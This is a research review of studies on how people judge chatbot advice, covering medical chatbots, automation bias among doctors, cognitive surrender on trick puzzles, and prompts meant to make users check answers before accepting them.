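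### Recognising bad medical advice

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 short chatbot conversations. The conversations covered five health problems, with two right replies and one wrong reply for each. The table shows how many people agreed that the advice was accurate, with the two right replies averaged.

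| Health problem | Right advice rated accurate | Wrong advice rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% |
| Rash | 76% | 22% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 75% | 36% |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% |
| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% |
| **All** | **75%** | **23%** |

If we count agreement as acceptance, d′ (discernment) is about 1.4 and c (caution) is close to zero. Discernment was better than in most of the experiments in earlier sections, including the medical one by Kim and colleagues, but some of the wrong replies here were blatant. For example, one told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous.

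The wrong reply that convinced the most people attributed a headache with visual disturbance to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which could have delayed treatment for a serious illness. More people believed the wrong advice about chest pain than the wrong advice about either a rash or heartburn. Denecke and Gabarron's figures therefore don't support their suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when a symptom is well known to be dangerous.

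Seven of the replies included a disclaimer, for example that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. Between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion after these replies, depending on the scenario. For replies without a disclaimer, the range was 41% to about 88%, although the 41% is inconsistent with the paper's other figures for neutral answers and disagreement.

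These ranges can't show whether disclaimers work. Six of the ten right replies had a disclaimer, but only one of the five wrong replies did, so comparing replies with and without disclaimers largely means comparing right and wrong advice. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and everyone saw the conversations in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without a clinician's check.

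A wish for a second opinion is also hard to interpret. It is sensible after false reassurance, but after correct advice to call an ambulance, a user who wants one might go straight to hospital or lose time by asking someone else.

Some readers may assume that a clear, thorough answer is correct. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT study in which people read medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They preferred the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

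#### People who depend on AI

Heavy users of AI may be worse at noticing medical errors. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment with 338 business students and another with 563 online workers. Each participant saw a patient's original hospital discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o, and was randomly assigned either a faithful version or one with errors in three places. Half of the participants saw key passages in bold.

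People trusted the faithful versions more, but the difference was smaller among people who scored high on *learned dependency*, a questionnaire measure of how habitually someone relies on AI to solve problems. Each extra point on the five-point dependency scale narrowed the gap in trust between right and wrong texts by an estimated 0.40 points in the student experiment and 0.46 points in the second experiment.

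Among the students, more dependent users seem to have distinguished less between right and wrong texts, rather than trusting all texts more. If the researchers coded wrong texts as 0 and right ones as 1, as is usual, each extra point of dependency went with 0.28 points more trust in wrong texts and 0.12 points less trust in right ones. Among the online workers, more dependent people trusted both kinds of text more, but the increase was larger for wrong texts.

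Bold text made no detectable difference in either experiment. This is discouraging because people could have found every error by comparing the two texts in front of them, while chatbot users rarely have the original document to check against.

Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned the errors and the bold text but measured people's dependency on AI without assigning it, so they can't establish that depending on AI makes people worse at judging it. For example, people who find medical texts difficult may both use AI more and miss more errors. The experiments also measured trust and did not test whether anyone would have followed the wrong instructions.

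### Similar symptoms, opposite advice

Lay people can fail to benefit from a chatbot even when the model can give the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. For each scenario, people chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

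When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and named a relevant condition more often.

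Some of the loss came from people passing over correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were relevant, and people listed 1.33, of which 39% were relevant. Random picks from the chatbot's suggestions would have been relevant 34% of the time, so people chose only slightly better than chance.

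This is the closest evidence in these trials on how patients might handle several AI answers to the same question, though the suggestions came from a single conversation. It gives little reason to expect that people who see two different diagnoses will choose the correct one.

#### Was it chance or wording?

In one case, two people using GPT-4o described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

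The model may have given different advice because the messages differed, rather than because of random sampling. Only the person who received the correct advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The other symptoms were alarming enough that the advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail.

Random sampling could also have contributed, and researchers can't separate the two causes with only one conversation per message. They would have to send each message many times. If the first message nearly always led to advice to rest and the second to advice to seek emergency care, the wording would explain the difference. If each message led to rest in some conversations and emergency care in others, chance would explain at least part of it.

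Bean and colleagues sampled each model 60 times per scenario with identical text. An overall average, such as GPT-4o's 64.7% for choosing the right course of action, doesn't show how much a model's answers to the same scenario varied. A model could get that average by being right about two-thirds of the time on every scenario, or by always being right on some scenarios and always wrong on others.

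Another part of the study suggests that most errors would have repeated. The researchers had a language model play the patient in place of the participants, ten times for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. In 26 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never. Overall, 128 of the 300 choices were wrong (57.3% accuracy), so at least 100 of the 128 must have come from combinations that were wrong all ten times.

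Repeating the conversation would therefore have led to a right choice for at most 28 of the 128 errors. The simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that asking several times would often have produced the same bad medical advice, which people might have taken as confirmation.

Teaching people to describe their symptoms fully might help more than telling them to ask again. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Someone who resends an incomplete message gets a new answer, but the message still lacks details such as when a headache started.

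The models in this study date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests but doubt that this will automatically help users, who would still have to describe the problem and recognise good advice.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that bears on whether knowing about AI is enough to protect people from its errors. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

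The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive error-free suggestions and the other half to receive suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three cases where they appeared, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

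The trial's abstract attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. However, the comparison group received correct suggestions for all six cases, so the difference combines two effects. Some doctors may have followed a wrong suggestion, while others may have ignored it but lacked the correct one the comparison group received. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these effects.

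The trial also had no group of untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the course prevented some mistakes. Wrong suggestions still made trained doctors perform much worse than those given correct ones, even though the doctors could consult other sources and did not have to use ChatGPT.

#### Medical knowledge as protection

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both lay people and doctors. They asked 623 lay people to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some people saw only its verdict and confidence, and others also saw an explanation by a language model. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with people's judgements without AI.

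| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Lay people still gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With the written explanation, AI help would lower accuracy if the AI were wrong more than about 39% of the time, since 13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1) is 0.39.

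The study also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. Xu explains in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people may use the AI's explanation to form their initial opinion.

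Another explanation is that the doctors had few right answers to give up. Without AI, their first choice was the right disease in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much, however readily they followed it.

The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. After adjusting for other factors, the share who were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. But a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer and then failed to find the right one would also count as deferential, so the measure reflects a lack of medical knowledge as well as a readiness to follow the AI.

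Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

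Doctors can also become less discerning when an answer appears well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 71% to 83%. The next table covers cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the model's. An answer counted as supported if the doctors judged that at least one of its cited sources backed it. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

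| Model's answer | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supporting source | 34% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Supporting source | 77% | 65% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Doctors were cautious about unsupported answers and fairly good at judging which were right. They were much less cautious about supported answers and worse at judging which were right. The researchers did not assign support at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to decide that its source supported it.

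Medical knowledge probably protects people more than knowledge of AI does, because they can compare the answer with what they already know. The evidence is indirect, as none of these trials gave AI training to both lay people and doctors and compared the results. A lay person who has had a five-minute lesson has neither the doctors' medical knowledge nor their 20 hours of training.

### When distrust helps and when it harms

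The Oxford control group, who did without chatbots, chose the right course of action about as often as chatbot users and were better at naming relevant conditions. People who completely distrusted those three chatbots would therefore have done no worse on average, provided that they looked the symptoms up elsewhere.

Distrust would have done more harm in the skin study, where AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of that gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point. People who ignored the AI would mainly have worried about more harmless moles, and would have missed few additional cancers.

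In an emergency, ignoring correct advice can be as dangerous as following wrong advice. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, 8% of people disagreed with correct advice about chest pain and 27% agreed with wrong advice. Suppose 1,000 people with symptoms of a heart attack ask a chatbot what to do, and it correctly tells 950 to call an ambulance and wrongly reassures 50. If they agreed and disagreed at the survey's rates and acted on their opinions, 76 would ignore the correct advice and about 14 would accept the false reassurance.

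If a lesson lowered acceptance of both kinds of advice by 10 percentage points, five fewer people would accept false reassurance, but 95 more would ignore the advice to call an ambulance. Giving extra weight to missed emergencies wouldn't make the lesson worthwhile, because both mistakes lead to them. The lesson would do less harm if people who distrusted the chatbot called a doctor or an emergency line at once.

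People may already tend to ignore good advice from machines. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. The same person can reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, so this finding is compatible with the trials in which wrong advice misled doctors.

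Wrong advice can also do harm after a patient has reached a doctor. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's mistaken diagnosis, so the doctor must both find the real problem and talk them out of the wrong one. No one knows how often either kind of mistake injures patients. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found very little evidence connecting AI-generated misinformation with lasting changes in behaviour or clinical harm. The trials described here used written cases, photographs and questionnaires, and did not follow patients making decisions about their own illnesses.

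A safer lesson might teach people to distrust reassurance more than warnings. Someone with worrying symptoms who doubts a chatbot's advice to stay at home risks at most an unnecessary call or visit, but someone who doubts its advice to seek urgent care could die. People in every group of the Oxford study tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, so extra doubt about reassurance would shift most of them toward the right level of urgency. It would also send more healthy people to doctors, and none of these trials measured how many.

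The Australian lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT whether their symptoms needed a doctor. That protects them from false reassurance, but people who would have waited at home without advice also lose the chance that ChatGPT would tell them to go to hospital.

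## Why do people who know a chatbot can err still accept its errors?

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so ignorance can't be the only reason they accept wrong answers. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers.

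Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking chatbot output, 75% said they check it at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

People may check chatbot answers less than they say they do. When Theta's answers came with links, most participants never opened one. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people in a study of ChatGPT rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often copied in the question and accepted the answer.

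### When accepting the answer is sensible

Users can know how often a chatbot is wrong without knowing which answers are wrong, and rejecting an answer helps only if they have a better source. In the survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but they won't catch a plausible error this way. One respondent asked for more useful information: "What categories are more reliable?"

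In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

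In the first of three experiments, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. The difference between 45.8% without AI and 31.5% with access to wrong advice is a better measure of the harm.

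People still did better on average with the AI than alone. It was wrong about half the time, so their average accuracy with it was about 51%, midway between 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Compared with working alone, accuracy was 25.2 points higher when the AI was right and 14.3 points lower when it was wrong. At these rates, access would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 64% of the time (25.2 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3) = 0.64). Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

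These averages don't show that people weighed the AI's accuracy before following it. People with access to the AI were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), and those who got more wrong advice were not detectably less confident. They seem not to have noticed how often it misled them.

### Would people check if it paid?

Checking a chatbot's answers takes time, and most checks find no error. One survey respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." If each check takes two minutes and the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, a user spends 20 minutes, on average, for each error found. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the average is 100 minutes. Spending that long to find one error is worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for trivia.

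If effort is the obstacle, a reward for accuracy should make people more careful. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. In a separate experiment, they gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The table covers puzzles on which people consulted the AI, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

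| Condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Payment and feedback together improved discernment (d′) considerably. People rejected far more of the wrong advice and followed slightly more of the right advice. Greater caution alone can't explain both changes. Extra effort probably contributed, because payment and feedback also raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a puzzle people attempted without AI.

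Feedback may have mattered as much as payment, but the experiment can't separate the two. People who learned that their own obvious answers were wrong could start to distrust obvious answers from the AI too, and all of its wrong answers were of that kind. If they did, they had earlier lacked a way to recognise the errors. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback.

Even with payment and feedback, people solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no AI. Haste does not seem to be the main cause of overreliance, since the time limit did not make people detectably more likely to follow wrong advice.

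### An AI that was nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment without feedback. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that was almost always wrong about these details.

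In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows one of these experiments, which had 843 people. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
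| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know, and they answered fewer questions correctly. When people weren't paid, accuracy across the experiments was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Lack of knowledge can't explain that drop, because similar people without AI got more of the same questions right.

Paying people raised their accuracy with AI from 9% to 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The increase was similar in each experiment (10% to 17%, 11% to 16%, and 7% to 14%). Payment narrowed the accuracy gap between people with and without AI by about two-fifths. Low motivation therefore explains part of the overreliance, though larger payments might have had more effect.

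In the experiment shown in the table, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically and payment still doubled accuracy, so paid participants must also have rejected more of the advice they saw.

Most of the paid participants' answers were still wrong, even though declining to answer was free. At the rates in the table, people with AI would lose an average of 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it would lose 3 cents. Payment gives people a reason to act on their doubts, but many of those with AI had few doubts and probably expected to win money. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated theirs at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without it. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks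 they are more than 50% likely to be right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't count as sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know which model they were using. Better-known models, including GPT-5.5, also failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect good answers. The experiments don't show whether participants accepted the advice uncritically or had a reasonable but mistaken belief that it was good. It is also unknown whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

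### Why wrong answers feel right

People may mistake an answer that is easy to read for one that is true. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research by Koriat and Bjork that found people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. The film experiments fit this explanation, since a short, definite answer raised confidence even when it was wrong. However, they did not compare fluent and awkward versions of the same answer. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether fluency, trust in AI, or less perceived downside to committing to an answer was responsible.

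A more important reason may be that people overestimate how often the chatbot is right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 right, but it averaged 13.7. Relying on ChatGPT was still reasonable, because 3,543 people in an earlier sample averaged only 9.5 without AI.

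Participants had little sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a possible reason: a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the work is a poor guide to how well the person understands the problem.

People in the Aalto study rated their own AI literacy on three scales. Only technical understanding was reliably related to overestimating their scores, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical use of AI were 0.10 and 0.05, which could be due to chance. Robin Welsch, a professor who worked on the study, summed up the finding as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is broader than the published evidence supports.

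Participants also rated their own technical understanding rather than being tested on it. People who rate their understanding generously may rate their answers generously too, so we can't conclude from the study that lessons about AI cause overconfidence. But people who said they understood the technology better did not score higher, so there is little reason to expect technical knowledge alone to protect them.

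### Doubts that lead nowhere

People sometimes doubt an answer and accept it anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. They had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. People who kept more of the errors tended to skip the task description and copy whole sections of the chatbot's text. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then adopted the wrong information.

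Some people copied answers carelessly, which fits the explanation that people avoid effort. Others hesitated and then gave in, which suggests that some noticed a possible problem but couldn't resolve it, or that the chatbot talked them out of their doubts. The study can't establish what caused these habits. Its time limits also made the chatbot's help necessary, so people had less time to check answers than they might at home.

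In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong advice, though there was no such link in the experiment with a time limit. People could check an answer using only the information in the puzzle. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. But checking an answer about a drug interaction requires medical knowledge or a reliable source.

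### Prompting people to think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. Like a notice beside the answer, it works when people are deciding. It can help people who are able to judge the answer but wouldn't otherwise make the effort. For people who lack the necessary knowledge, it mostly just adds time.

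Answering a question before seeing a chatbot's advice does not prevent overreliance. Everyone in Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment did so, yet many still switched to wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell whether answering first reduced switching. Answering first may also make people cling to their own mistakes, and many chatbot users have no answer to start from.

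Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. Liu and colleagues warn that such measures can also cause underreliance, and suggest using them only when someone's behaviour signals a problem, so that other users aren't interrupted.

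Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts they had designed with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

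People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from people who just clicked the button. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound drafts, though this could be chance, so looking for assumptions did not seem to make people suspicious of every draft. It also did not detectably increase their mental workload.

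A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts these results. In that analysis, prompting people to look for assumptions made accurate feedback less likely than giving them no prompt. But it also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, even though their raw accuracy on those tasks was lower. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong feedback. If so, the prompt helped more than the simpler comparison suggests.

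Lessons and reminders to check could work together, because a reminder is more useful to someone who knows how to check. Clerc and colleagues' French workshop gave pupils practice in asking follow-up questions. Welsch suggests that making people send several prompts could help them judge their own performance. Nobody in the Aalto study had to do this, and if a chatbot repeated the same mistake, people might only become more confident.

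A short reminder to check would interrupt people less. Kelley and colleagues showed people sample notices and asked them to highlight the words they liked or disliked. People marked "Verify the results" as helpful four times as often as unhelpful, but "but AI can make mistakes" only 1.5 times as often. Some wanted instructions on how to check. People particularly disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results, so they would probably dislike a notice that asking again may produce a different answer.

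Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, advise companies to tell users how to check answers and to avoid vague, repeated warnings. But the wording users prefer may not prevent errors. Users in Ghosh and colleagues' study found the "what if" prompt more helpful than the one about assumptions, although people who saw the "what if" prompt accepted more faulty drafts.
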